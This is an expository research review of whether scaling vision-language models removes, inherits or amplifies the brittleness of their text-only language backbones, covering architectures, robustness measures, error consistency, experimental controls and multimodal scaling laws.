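# Does scaling vision-language models remove or amplify the weaknesses of single-modality models?

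## Vision-language models and the two predictions about their weaknesses

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and usually answers in text. A user can give it a photograph of a receipt and ask for the total, or a chart and ask which year was highest. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the openly available Qwen2.5-VL are earlier examples that researchers have studied closely. Engineers build most VLMs on a large language model, a network that learned from text alone. Language models have well-documented weaknesses. They pick up word patterns that happen to predict the right answer in their training data, and they fail when the pattern breaks. Some researchers expect these weaknesses to fade when engineers add images and then make the whole system bigger, while others expect them to stay or get worse.

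### How the models work

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. A picture isn't made of words, so the software first cuts it into small squares called patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 256 patches at the common patch size of 14 by 14 pixels.

The usual design is late fusion. The patches go into a vision encoder, a separate network already trained on images, which produces vectors describing what each part of the picture contains. A projector, often a small network, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then receives the converted image and the user's question as one sequence and writes the answer one token at a time. This pretrained language model is called the system's backbone. *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards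 Omni-Modality?* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this design and notes that almost all existing multimodal models extend an off-the-shelf language model in a similar way. Developers can freeze the language model and train only the parts around it, or they can fine-tune it too, which means continuing its training on image data. Fine-tuning changes the backbone, so its behaviour on plain text can shift as well. The amount of extra training varies widely. LLaVA-1.5-7B used about 600,000 image-instruction pairs, while Qwen2-VL-7B used more than 1.4 trillion multimodal tokens.

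Early fusion does away with the encoder. A single network takes in text tokens and raw image patches from the start, with little more than a linear layer to bring the patches to the right size. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) train such models from scratch on both modalities (types of input). They call models trained this way native, a term that also covers late-fusion models whose encoder and language model both start untrained. Training history matters at least as much as architecture here, because a native model isn't built from a text-only model and so can't inherit weaknesses from one. It may still learn the same weaknesses from the text in its own training mix.

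Contrastive models instead score how well an image and a text match, so they can pick the best of several captions but can't write one. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text. Training moves the vectors of a matching image and caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The image encoder of a contrastive model often serves as the vision encoder of a late-fusion VLM.

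"Scaling" any of these means increasing the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of training data, or the compute, which is the total arithmetic done in training. For an early-fusion model, Shukor and colleagues estimate compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and for late fusion they add the encoder's compute. "Bigger" is therefore ambiguous for a late-fusion model, which may have a bigger language backbone with the same encoder, a bigger encoder, or the same parts trained on more pictures. A finding about one of these doesn't automatically apply to the others.

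### Brittleness, inheritance and amplification

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers yes when asked whether there are two monarch butterflies in a certain image, but no when asked whether the image shows two monarch butterflies. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) reports this example and also tests the effect of altering the images while keeping the questions the same. Shrinking an image to nine-tenths of its size removes nothing that a person would need to answer the question, yet it changed the same model's answer about 8 percent of the time on one set of natural photographs.

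From here on, brittleness means a loss of accuracy when the input changes in a way that should not change the answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues count changed answers, which is slightly different because an answer can also change from wrong to right. Brittleness differs from low accuracy. A model that answers yes to everything scores 50 percent on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, however they are worded. A model can also score 90 percent with each of two wordings and still contradict itself on as many as a fifth of the questions, if its errors fall on different questions each time. A single average score doesn't show whether a model's answers change with the wording.

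Suppose a language model loses 10 points of accuracy when someone rewords the questions. If a VLM built on it also loses 10 points on comparable questions, the weakness is inherited. If the VLM loses 15, the weakness is amplified, and the excess over the backbone is 5 points. If a larger VLM has an excess of 8 points over its own larger backbone, and the excess keeps growing with model size, that is amplification by scale. A VLM can also have weaknesses that its language backbone never had, such as changing its butterfly answer when the picture moves two pixels to the left.

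### Why images might help

The prediction that vision-language models will remove the weaknesses of text-only models rests on an argument about what text lacks. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language, which is what speakers intend to communicate. They argue that a system given only the forms cannot learn this relation. They imagine a highly intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable connecting two English speakers, each stranded on a separate island. By tracking statistical patterns, the octopus learns to predict how one speaker replies to the other, then cuts the cable and replies in that speaker's place. It can manage small talk, but when the other speaker is being chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to offer because it has never connected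 the word "stick" to a stick. On this view, more text would not have helped.

Data that ties words to things would help. Bender and Koller mention photographs as one candidate, and they allow that a learner with such data could conceivably pick up meaning, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. But the data must be paired, so that the words and the picture describe the same thing. In another of their thought experiments, a language model gets a huge pile of unlabelled photos with no link to its text, and it is no better off.

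Findings that Bender and Koller cite about BERT, a Google language model from 2018, connect this argument to brittleness. BERT did very well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but dropped to chance when researchers added near-copies of the items with one piece negated. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it relied on the wording they shared, and it scored well below chance on items where that overlap was misleading. If a model relies on such cues because it lacks better information, seeing the situation that the sentences describe might provide it.

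The classic statement of this idea is *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020), which describes five successive "world scopes": small text collections, the written internet, perception, physical action and social life. Text leaves out what everyone can already see, which linguists call reporting bias, and video would fill in some of what is missing. Bisk and colleagues expected a learner with perception to handle rare cases better than any text-only system could, and they proposed questions like whether a particular car will fit through a particular tunnel. But they expected perception to solve only part of the problem. They wrote that a system that has only watched the world would probably still fail to say whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee, because it has never thrown one.

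*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and New York University whose senior authors include Yann LeCun and Saining Xie, defends this argument. It calls text "a lossy compression of reality" and compares language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who can describe the shadows on the wall but have never seen what casts them. It also argues, on practical grounds, that good text is running out but visual data is not. The hope is for cross-modal transfer, in which learning from one modality improves performance in another. *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text*, a blog post by a sceptic, describes this hope as something of an obsession at the leading laboratories.

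Tong and colleagues focus more on capabilities than on shortcuts. *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether pictures can remove a text shortcut. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. An image generator draws the first sentence, and the second is judged against the drawing. Word overlap between the sentences should then matter less, since one of them is now a picture. A contrastive-style similarity score lost little accuracy on items that block the usual shortcuts, but it was less accurate overall. GPT-4o, given the same kind of drawings, lost considerable accuracy on those items, as did a text-only model.

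*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) also challenges the premise. It reports controlled experiments in which language models acquire useful expectations about the visual world from text alone, and it takes this as support for the idea that one modality can be enough to learn a unified representation of the world. If that's right, a text-only learner like Bender and Koller's octopus can know more about physical objects than they allow, and training on images has fewer weaknesses to correct.

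### Why the weaknesses might stay or grow

In a late-fusion VLM, the language backbone still does the reasoning. It receives images as extra input vectors and processes them with the tendencies it learned from text. If the model is asked for the colour of a banana in a photograph, "yellow" is a good guess whether or not it uses the photo. Researchers call this tendency to rely on the wording of the question, or on stored knowledge, a language prior. Training on ordinary photographs does little to penalise it, because most bananas in them are yellow.

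Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, gives a broader version of the case in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025). He thinks language models learn large collections of rules of thumb, because their training rewards anything that predicts the next token and a rule of thumb is easier to learn than a model of the world. His examples include a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers could work out the state of the board from the network's internal activity, which looked like evidence of real understanding. Other researchers then found that it used rules such as "if B4 has not come up before A4, then B4 is empty", which don't hold in every game.

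Spiegel argues that attaching a second modality adds a new problem. Because the parts are trained separately and towards different goals, the image and text sides can differ in what counts as the meaning of an input. He is writing about human-level AI in general, not brittleness scores, and he offers an argument without measurements. His remedy is learning through physical interaction. He does not claim that the problem grows with model size. His essay supports the prediction that vision-language models inherit the weaknesses of single-modality models, with some added weakness from combining them.

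Other researchers have tried to identify the added weaknesses. Shukor and colleagues warn that starting from single-modality models may introduce biases that keep the combined model from fully using the connections between image and text. *Blinded by Language* reports that VLMs recognise objects less accurately than their own vision encoders do, but are better at counting and at relations between objects. *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* attributes the failure to a mismatch between visual and linguistic representations, and argues that scale is unlikely to fix it because each modality carries information that the other lacks.

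The boldest prediction comes from Goyal and Kukreja (2026), in *The Expense of Seeing*. They argue that as the language model grows, its reasoning improves quickly, but the projector passes it no more visual detail than before. They propose comparing a VLM's score when it gets a picture with its score when it gets an exact written description of the same content. They predict that the gap will widen with scale, even as ordinary benchmark scores rise. They call this the Divergence Law, though they present it as a hypothesis.

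There are two reasons to be cautious about it. Engineers can let more image information reach the language model by enlarging the encoder and passing on more image tokens. And a widening gap between text and image performance isn't quite amplification as defined above, because the gap could widen even if the model improved at everything, as long as it improved faster on text.

The two camps share some concerns. Tong and colleagues are also unhappy with the usual recipe, partly because a pretrained backbone makes it hard to tell what a VLM learned from images and what it already knew from text. The camps disagree about where shortcuts come from. If models rely on surface cues because text never gave them access to the things words refer to, paired images supply that access. If they rely on surface cues because training rewards any cue that works, images add more cues to exploit, and more data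 of the same kind won't change what training rewards. Both explanations could be true of different weaknesses, which is one reason to distrust any single verdict on "robustness".

### What forecasters have riding on it

Anyone predicting how soon AI systems will work unsupervised has to guess how reliable they will be, and small differences in reliability matter a lot. For example, an assistant might have to read 100 screenshots correctly to finish a job. If its errors are independent, it will finish about 37 percent of the time at 99 percent accuracy per screenshot, and about 90 percent of the time at 99.9 percent. Brittleness casts doubt on the 99 percent figure, because it came from a test with one wording and one image size, while users' wordings and image sizes vary.

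If scaling removes the weaknesses, the large amount of image and video data still to come should improve reliability as well as add new skills, and a forecaster can treat it as a replacement for the text that is running out. If VLMs simply inherit the weaknesses, how robust text-only models have been remains a fair guide to how VLMs will handle a reworded question, and the extra data changes little. If scaling amplifies the weaknesses, benchmark averages would keep rising while reliability lagged further behind them.

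Rosenfeld and colleagues found that a model is more likely to be right on questions where its answers stay stable. This is somewhat reassuring, but it compares questions within a given model. It doesn't show whether accuracy and stability rise together from one generation of models to the next, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

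## How to separate inherited, added and removed weaknesses

A single benchmark score can't show whether a VLM's weakness came from its backbone. That takes several models tested on the same questions, in more than one form, and a few quantities defined precisely enough to compare. Brittleness is the simplest:

brittleness = accuracy on clean inputs − accuracy on altered inputs

The effect of multimodal training on the language side is a difference between two such numbers:

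training effect = VLM's brittleness on text − backbone's brittleness on text

A positive training effect means amplification, and a negative one means that training removed some of the weakness. With a frozen language model, the training effect is zero by construction. The third quantity compares two forms of the same content within one model:

text-image gap = VLM's accuracy on text − its accuracy on the same content as images

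A study of scale has to state which of these differences it tracks, because scaling can increase one and decrease another. For example, a large VLM might handle reworded text better than its backbone but still fall further behind on images than a small VLM does.

A training effect of zero can mean that the VLM fails on the same questions as its backbone, or that training fixed some failures and caused an equal number of new ones. Telling these apart requires comparing the two models' results on each question.

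### Same questions, same wrong answers

Suppose a backbone and the VLM built on it both answer the same 1,000 text questions correctly. A researcher rewords every question, and each model now gets 200 wrong. Both have a brittleness of 20 points. These invented counts show how their failures overlap:

| | VLM right | VLM wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Backbone wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
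| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The 120 questions that both models get wrong may reflect inherited weaknesses. Only the backbone fails another 80, so the VLM has removed those failures, and only the VLM fails a different 80, which are new. Each model fails 200 of the 1,000 questions, so if they failed independently, we would expect them to share only 40 failures.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this kind of comparison into a score called error consistency. They start with the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, which is 0.84 here. Two independent models with 80 percent accuracy would reach 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the observed excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess:

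κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

Zero means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same questions. Subtracting chance agreement matters because accurate models agree most of the time anyway. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two independent observers who are each right 95 percent of the time agree on 90.5 percent of items.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that when two models are equally accurate, κ equals the share of results that one would have copied from the other if it produced the rest independently. In the example, the VLM behaves as if it had copied half of its backbone's successes and failures. When accuracies differ, the maximum possible κ is lower. A VLM with 90 percent accuracy and a backbone with 60 percent can reach only about 0.29, even if the backbone also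 fails on every question that the VLM gets wrong. A low κ for a much improved VLM is therefore weak evidence against inheritance. Estimates of κ are also noisy. In the paper's simulations, the 95 percent interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions.

Matching wrong answers are stronger evidence of an inherited weakness than matching failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When Llama 3.2 90B Vision and the text-only Llama 3.1 70B both erred, they picked the same wrong option 97 percent of the time, which fits the fact that the vision model builds on the related language model. Random picking would give 33 percent, but the average pair of models agreed 60 percent of the time when both erred, because some wrong options are likely choices for almost every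 model.

Chance agreement therefore needs a careful definition. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends error consistency with the probabilities that models assign to each option, but its chance level assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead use all the other models in their sample to estimate how likely each wrong option is to be chosen. For example, suppose the backbone and VLM in the table give the same wrong answer on 90 of their 120 shared failures. If wrong answers spread evenly over three wrong options, 40 matches are expected by chance, so the excess is 50. If unrelated models match 60 percent of the time, 72 matches are expected and the excess is only 18.

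Even near-perfect agreement doesn't prove that one model descends from another. Kim and colleagues found a Google model and one from the company Writer that chose the same wrong option 99.87 percent of the time, with no publicly stated link between them. They also found that more accurate models agree more on wrong answers, whoever made them. A study of scale should therefore use unrelated models about as accurate as the pair being compared as its baseline. Otherwise the general rise in agreement could be mistaken for inheritance that grows with size. Matching errors also don't show that two models work the same way inside. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to sorting programs, which can use different methods and return the same list.

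### Points, odds or error rates

Suppose a small VLM scores 60 percent on text and 40 percent on the same content shown as images, while a large one scores 90 and 80 percent. The text-image gap has halved, from 20 percentage points to 10.

If we compare odds instead, the gap between text and images doesn't change with scale. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 60 percent means odds of 1.5. For both the small model and the large one, the odds on text are 2.25 times the odds on images. But the gap grows with scale if we compare error rates. The small model errs 1.5 times as often on images as on text (60 percent against 40), while the large one errs twice as often (20 percent against 10).

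Real results can split in the same way. *Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026) tested 23 VLMs on questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two people is out of touch with modern times. The scene never contains enough information to answer, so the right answer is always "unknown". Each model saw each scene once as text and once as a generated picture. The last two rows of the table show the scores for the smallest and largest models of one family, and the ratios calculated from those scores.

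| Model | Right on text | Right on images | Gap in points | Odds ratio | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (invented) | 60% | 40% | 20 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Large (invented) | 90% | 80% | 10 | 2.25 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.4% | 12.9% | 34.5 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.0% | 85.2% | 9.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

As model size increases, the gap shrinks when measured in points or odds but grows when measured as a ratio of error rates. Rezaei and colleagues also report a second, somewhat different set of image scores for these two models, which shows the same pattern on all three measures.

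Public health researchers have dealt with this problem for years. *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* (Jackson, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) notes real cases in which the difference between groups fell while the ratio between them rose, and suggests reporting both. A ratio also depends on whether it counts right or wrong answers. In the invented example, the ratio of right answers falls from 1.5 to about 1.1 while the ratio of wrong answers rises.

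Psychologists have the same problem when they try to infer an underlying ability from a percentage. *Discourse on measurement* gives the example of two influences on memory strength. Their effects can add up, yet appear to reinforce or weaken each other in the share of items that people recall, because recall can't go below zero or above 100 percent. Similarly, switching from text to images could reduce the ability of a small and a large VLM by the same amount and still produce gaps of different sizes between their text and image scores.

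The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how many extra mistakes to expect in 1,000 documents needs percentage points. The ratio of error rates shows how many times as often a user would have to correct the model after switching from text to screenshots. Odds are a reasonable choice for asking whether the underlying loss of ability from using images has changed, though that assumes ability behaves like log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Researchers should explain their choice of measure, and ideally make it before seeing the results.

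Some findings don't depend on the choice of measure. If the larger model does better on text and worse on images, the gap grows on every measure. Calculating all of them takes little work. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) did this for a difference between models that was much smaller on real data than on an easy benchmark. The direction was the same in points, log-odds and error reduction, and in all eight training runs. But the share of the benchmark difference that didn't carry over to the real data was 78.5 percent in points and 60 percent as error reduction.

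Guessing can also make a small model look less brittle than a larger one. On questions with four options, a tiny model that guesses scores 25 percent on both clean and altered inputs, so its brittleness is zero. A larger model that scores 80 percent on clean inputs and 70 percent on altered ones has a brittleness of 10 points. Brittleness increases with size here only because the tiny model had no accuracy above chance to lose.

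### The full experiment

In a complete experiment, researchers start with text-only backbones of several sizes and make two copies of each. They give one copy multimodal training and train the other further on text alone, using the same amount of compute. They then test the original and both copies on clean and altered text, and also give the multimodal copy the same clean and altered questions as images. Repeating each kind of training several times shows how much the results vary by chance.

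The text-only copy is there to catch forgetting. Further training on narrow material can overwrite what a network learned earlier. A language model fine-tuned on short captions might cope less well with reworded questions even if no picture had ever reached it. Here are invented figures for brittleness on text, in percentage points:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Original backbone | 10 | 6 |
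| Backbone after more text | 12 | 11 |
| VLM | 14 | 12 |

The small VLM is 2 points more brittle than its text-only copy and the large VLM is 1 point more brittle than its own, so the part of the damage due to images shrinks with size. Most of the damage to the large model came from further training of any kind. Without the middle row, the table would show only the total training effect, 4 points for the small model and 6 for the large one, and scale would appear to amplify the weakness.

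Matching the compute lets the text-only copy train on more text. If a training example has 50 text tokens and an image of 256 patches, the text-only copy can train on about six times as much text for the same compute, because compute rises roughly with the number of tokens. If that copy turns out less brittle, the extra text may be the reason. A second text-only run on exactly the same captions, at lower compute, would help test this.

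Researchers can also test a copy of the model saved between training stages. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile et al., 2026) describes the usual two stages for models such as LLaVA. The first trains only the projector, and the second also trains the language model. A text-image gap after the first stage can't come from forgetting, because the language model hasn't changed yet. Comparing the saved copy with the final model shows how much of the gap the second stage adds or removes.

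A VLM also has more parameters than its backbone. *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models that neglect one of their inputs, warns that the extra trainable parameters might raise scores even when the visual input is irrelevant. To control for this, a third copy could be trained on images paired with the wrong captions. It would have the same number of parameters and use the same compute, but its training data wouldn't link words to pictures. This control is imperfect because such training may teach the model to ignore pictures.

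Smaller experiments leave other questions open. If researchers test only clean inputs, they can't tell a brittle model from a weak one. If they test only images, a mistake could come from the encoder, the projector or the language model. Text-only tests can't show whether seeing the scene helps. Testing models of one size doesn't show the effect of scale, and testing several sizes doesn't isolate it if the larger models also had different training data. A native model has no backbone to compare with, so the nearest substitute is a text-only model trained from scratch on the same text.

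### Effective robustness

Researchers who can't afford to train all these models can compare existing ones, but they need to allow for differences in accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of two image classifiers. One falls from 80 percent accuracy on the standard test to 75 percent on a changed one, and the other falls from 90 to 76. The second is still more accurate on the changed test, but it lost 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

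Their solution is to ask what a typical model would score. They tested 204 classifiers and plotted each one's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, against its accuracy on newly collected ones. The 78 models with ordinary training fell almost exactly on a straight line once both axes used log-odds. The line gives an expected score on the changed test for any score on the standard test, and the rest is a simple subtraction:

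effective robustness = accuracy on altered inputs − accuracy expected from the clean score

If models that score 90 percent on clean inputs typically score 80 percent on altered ones, a model with the same clean score that gets 84 percent on altered inputs has an effective robustness of 4 points. To apply this measure to VLMs, a researcher could plot altered accuracy against clean accuracy for text-only models of many sizes, fit a line, and check whether VLMs fall below it on text.

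A training method can lower both of a model's scores and still leave it above the line, so positive effective robustness doesn't always mean the method helped. Taori and colleagues found this with classifiers trained to resist deliberate tampering. On a test with neighbouring video frames, these classifiers' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but for one common architecture the training lowered accuracy on the hardest frames by an average of 8.5 points.

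Differences in training data are a bigger problem, and they always exist between a VLM and its backbone. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The CLIP models looked more robust when the clean test was ImageNet, but the result reversed when the clean test was made from YFCC. Each group scored lower on the clean test made from the other group's data, which lowered the score it was expected to reach under distribution shift. CLIP's apparent advantage shrank when the comparison accounted for both clean tests at once.

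The relationship may not be a straight line either. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that it stays curved, even after the usual rescaling, on datasets with misleading cues, which are central to the argument about VLMs. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) shows how to construct exceptions to the straight line by switching at random between a working model and pure guessing. A VLM that used the picture for some questions and guessed on the rest would resemble this mixture, so it could fall off the line without being any more or less robust when it did use the picture.

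### Blank images and perception checks

Other controls need only one model. In a blank-image test, the model gets the same question with a black image in place of the picture. If it still answers correctly, the question didn't require the picture. Suppose a VLM scores 70 percent with the real pictures and 55 percent with black ones. If a benchmark report gave only the 70, readers couldn't tell how much of that score was available from the wording alone.

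The black-image test doesn't show how the model uses a real picture, which it may rely on even for questions it could have guessed without one. A black image is also an unusual input, and a model that refuses to answer or comments on the darkness will seem to rely on language less than it does. Swapping pictures between questions, which Sim and colleagues describe, keeps the inputs natural. But a swapped picture can supply false evidence, so a drop in accuracy can reflect both the loss of the right picture and the influence of the wrong one. Neither test isolates information that exists only in the combination of picture and text. Partial information decomposition, a mathematical method, is meant to measure that information.

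A perception check tests whether the model can report the visual fact it needs to answer the main question. If the model reports that fact correctly but still gets the main question wrong, poor perception is a less likely explanation. Rezaei and colleagues asked which person in a scene had the relevant trait, for example which one looked wealthier. LLaVA-OneVision-7B got this right about 93 percent of the time, but it gave the correct answer, "unknown", to fewer than one in ten of the main questions about the pictures.

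Such a check can overstate what a model detects. This one offered two choices, so a model that detected the difference in only 80 percent of scenes and guessed on the rest would score 90 percent. Rezaei and colleagues also used a Qwen VLM to filter the generated pictures and then tested Qwen models among others, so the filter may have favoured pictures that such models can interpret easily. The direct question also tells the model what to look for, and a model that can identify the wealthier person when asked may not detect wealth when the question is about something else.

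## Scaling laws and controlled training

Researchers who study scaling laws come closest to running the full experiment, because they train dozens or hundreds of models under controlled conditions. But they usually measure loss instead of brittleness. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Researchers average this over many tokens, and a lower average means better predictions. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

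### The law for one modality

The standard formula comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on Chinchilla, a text-only language model:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from too small a model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from too little data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. Researchers train many models and fit the constants to the results. With Chinchilla's α of 0.339, doubling the parameters cuts the model-size term by about 21 percent and leaves E unchanged.

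*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reported similar curves for images, video, mathematics and combined image-text data, all with the same network design. It also estimated how much information pictures and their captions share. This amount followed a scaling law too, but it can't grow forever because it can't exceed the information in the caption.

### Competition between modalities

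Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, extended the formula to models that learn from two kinds of data at once. They ran more than 250 experiments with seven kinds, including text, images, captioned images and speech. For a model trained on equal amounts of kinds i and j, they proposed:

L(N, Di, Dj) = [L(N, Di) + L(N, Dj)]/2 − C + A′/N^α′ + B′/(Di + Dj)^β′

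The part in square brackets, divided by two, is the average loss of two separate models, one for each kind of data. C is the most that joint training can reduce the loss when the two kinds have something in common. The last two terms are the loss added by competition, because one network of limited size must learn both kinds from limited data. This added loss shrinks as the model and its data grow, while C stays the same, so a small joint model can do worse than two separate ones and a large one can do better.

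For speech and text, the formula predicted that crossover would take the least compute at 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed over. This was one test on one pair of modalities, and the figures don't apply to images. The fitted α was 0.31 for speech alone but 0.13 for images alone, so doubling the parameters cuts the model-size term by 19 percent for speech and 9 percent for images.

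They call the saving from joint training "synergy." The rest of this report uses the word in its narrower sense from information theory, to mean information about the answer that a model can get only by reading both modalities together.

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 native models on images and text, with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters (those used for any one token). Early fusion did slightly better than late fusion at small sizes, but the difference disappeared as compute grew. The table compares their fitted exponents with published ones for text-only models, and the last column shows how loss falls with compute.

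| Model | Loss measured on | α | β | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Text | – | – | −0.048 |
| Chinchilla | Text | 0.339 | 0.285 | – |
| Early fusion | Text | 0.308 | 0.338 | −0.042 |
| Early fusion | Image captions | 0.311 | 0.339 | −0.061 |
| Early fusion | Documents with images | 0.297 | 0.338 | −0.046 |
| Early fusion | Average of the three | 0.301 | 0.335 | −0.049 |
| Late fusion | Average of the three | 0.290 | 0.338 | −0.049 |

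An exponent of −0.049 means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. The same increase lowers it by 13 percent for captions and 9 percent for plain text. These rates are close to GPT-3's, so adding images doesn't seem to change the general pace of improvement. The remaining differences are hard to interpret because the studies used different training data.

The late-fusion models were also natively multimodal, so their tie with the early-fusion models is limited evidence of whether vision-language models inherit weaknesses from single-modality models. The result suggests that a separate encoder does no harm in itself, but it doesn't show what happens when the language model has already learned biases from a large amount of text.

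### What images do to text

An average over text and captions can hide worse performance on text, so several groups have measured text separately. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion multimodal tokens. Adding video did not change how well the models predicted ordinary web text, or improved it slightly, while adding captioned images made it slightly worse. They suspected the captions more than the images, because captions are written differently from web pages. The caption sets that differed most from web text also worsened text prediction the most.

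In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate how much more compute a multimodal model needs to match a text-only model's loss on text. They trained early-fusion models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters on 250 billion text tokens and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. The estimated increase is 4.7 percent with one multimodal token for every ten text tokens, 9.8 percent with two, and 16.9 percent with three. Adding multimodal data in these amounts without removing any text raises compute by 10, 20 or 30 percent. By this estimate, a developer who does that has enough compute to avoid doing worse on text, though perhaps only with a different balance between model size and data. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks were about the same with and without images.

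*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, separated the effect of the images from that of the captions. The group trained pairs of models at the same six sizes. Both models in a pair got the same captions in the same order, but one got the real images and the other got blank padding of the same length. This is close to the wrong-caption control described earlier, but without false information. On plain text, the paired models' losses differed by at most 0.13 percent, and by almost nothing on average. The images themselves neither improved nor worsened average text prediction, which supports the suspicion about captions.

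Pictures helped the models predict accompanying text, and the benefit grew with compute. At the smallest compute budget the blank-image model's loss was 3.35 percent higher than its partner's, and at the largest it was 8.09 percent higher. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the gap by about 1.8. The gap is a percentage of a loss that falls with compute, but the absolute benefit would shrink only if the loss fell by more than half, and losses fall much more slowly than that. This is evidence against the idea that bigger models increasingly ignore the picture, at least for ordinary web documents and at these sizes. A model could still use pictures more on average but ignore them when the wording strongly suggests an answer. Wu and colleagues caution that their curves don't show how much results would vary across repeated training runs.

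Training on images also helped with some text-only problems. On 15 text tests of spatial reasoning, the largest image-trained model scored 44.25 percent and its counterpart trained with blank images scored 39.87. Size mattered far more than images, since the blank-image models improved from 15.10 to 39.87 percent as they grew. The advantage from images showed no steady trend with size. It was 3.6 points at 128 million parameters, about 1.2 at 590 and 874 million, and 4.4 at 3 billion. The group's earlier study found a gap that widened with size on two such tasks, but its multimodal models had also been trained on more text than the models they were compared with.

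In one of the tests, the model must produce a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a given order. The largest image-trained model solved 27.6 percent of the problems, compared with 21.0 percent for its blank-image partner. The image-trained model produced fewer than half as many legal plans that missed the goal (523 against 1,121), but about twice as many plans with a forbidden move, such as picking up a block that has another on top of it (882 against 427). Part of the difference in forbidden moves may arise because many of the blank-image model's failed plans stopped too early and so had fewer chances to include one. Still, the results show how training on images can reduce one type of error while another becomes more common.

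### Where visual ability comes from

*Learning to See Before Seeing* reports more than 100 controlled experiments, which took 500,000 GPU-hours, on VLMs built from already trained language models. In the main series, the researchers trained 3-billion-parameter language models on 30 billion tokens of text, changing only the kind of text. They then turned each one into a VLM in the same way. Any difference between the VLMs should therefore come from the text used to train their language models.

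Text rich in reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, made the VLMs better at visual questions. Adding more of it kept helping until it made up about 75 percent of the training data. Descriptions of how things look also helped, but a small amount was enough. The researchers searched for the best mixture and chose one with about 60 percent reasoning text and 15 percent visual description. Average scores on visual questions varied modestly across the mixtures in that search, from 30.7 to 32.7 percent.

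They repeated part of the experiment with two other vision encoders. On reasoning-heavy tests, more reasoning text improved results by similar amounts with all three encoders. On perception tests, the pattern varied by encoder. They also found that removing perception examples from the visual tuning stage hurt performance on reading text and charts, and on general questions about pictures, more than removing reasoning examples did. They concluded that visual reasoning comes mainly from language pretraining, while perception depends more on the encoder and on visual tuning.

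The encoder comparison is the better evidence for this conclusion. In the removal experiment, the researchers drew their tuning data from a collection with 1.8 million perception examples and only 0.6 million reasoning examples. Removing perception examples may have hurt more partly because there were more of them. The models were also weak, with baseline scores of 17.74 percent on text and charts and 25.75 percent on questions that need background knowledge.

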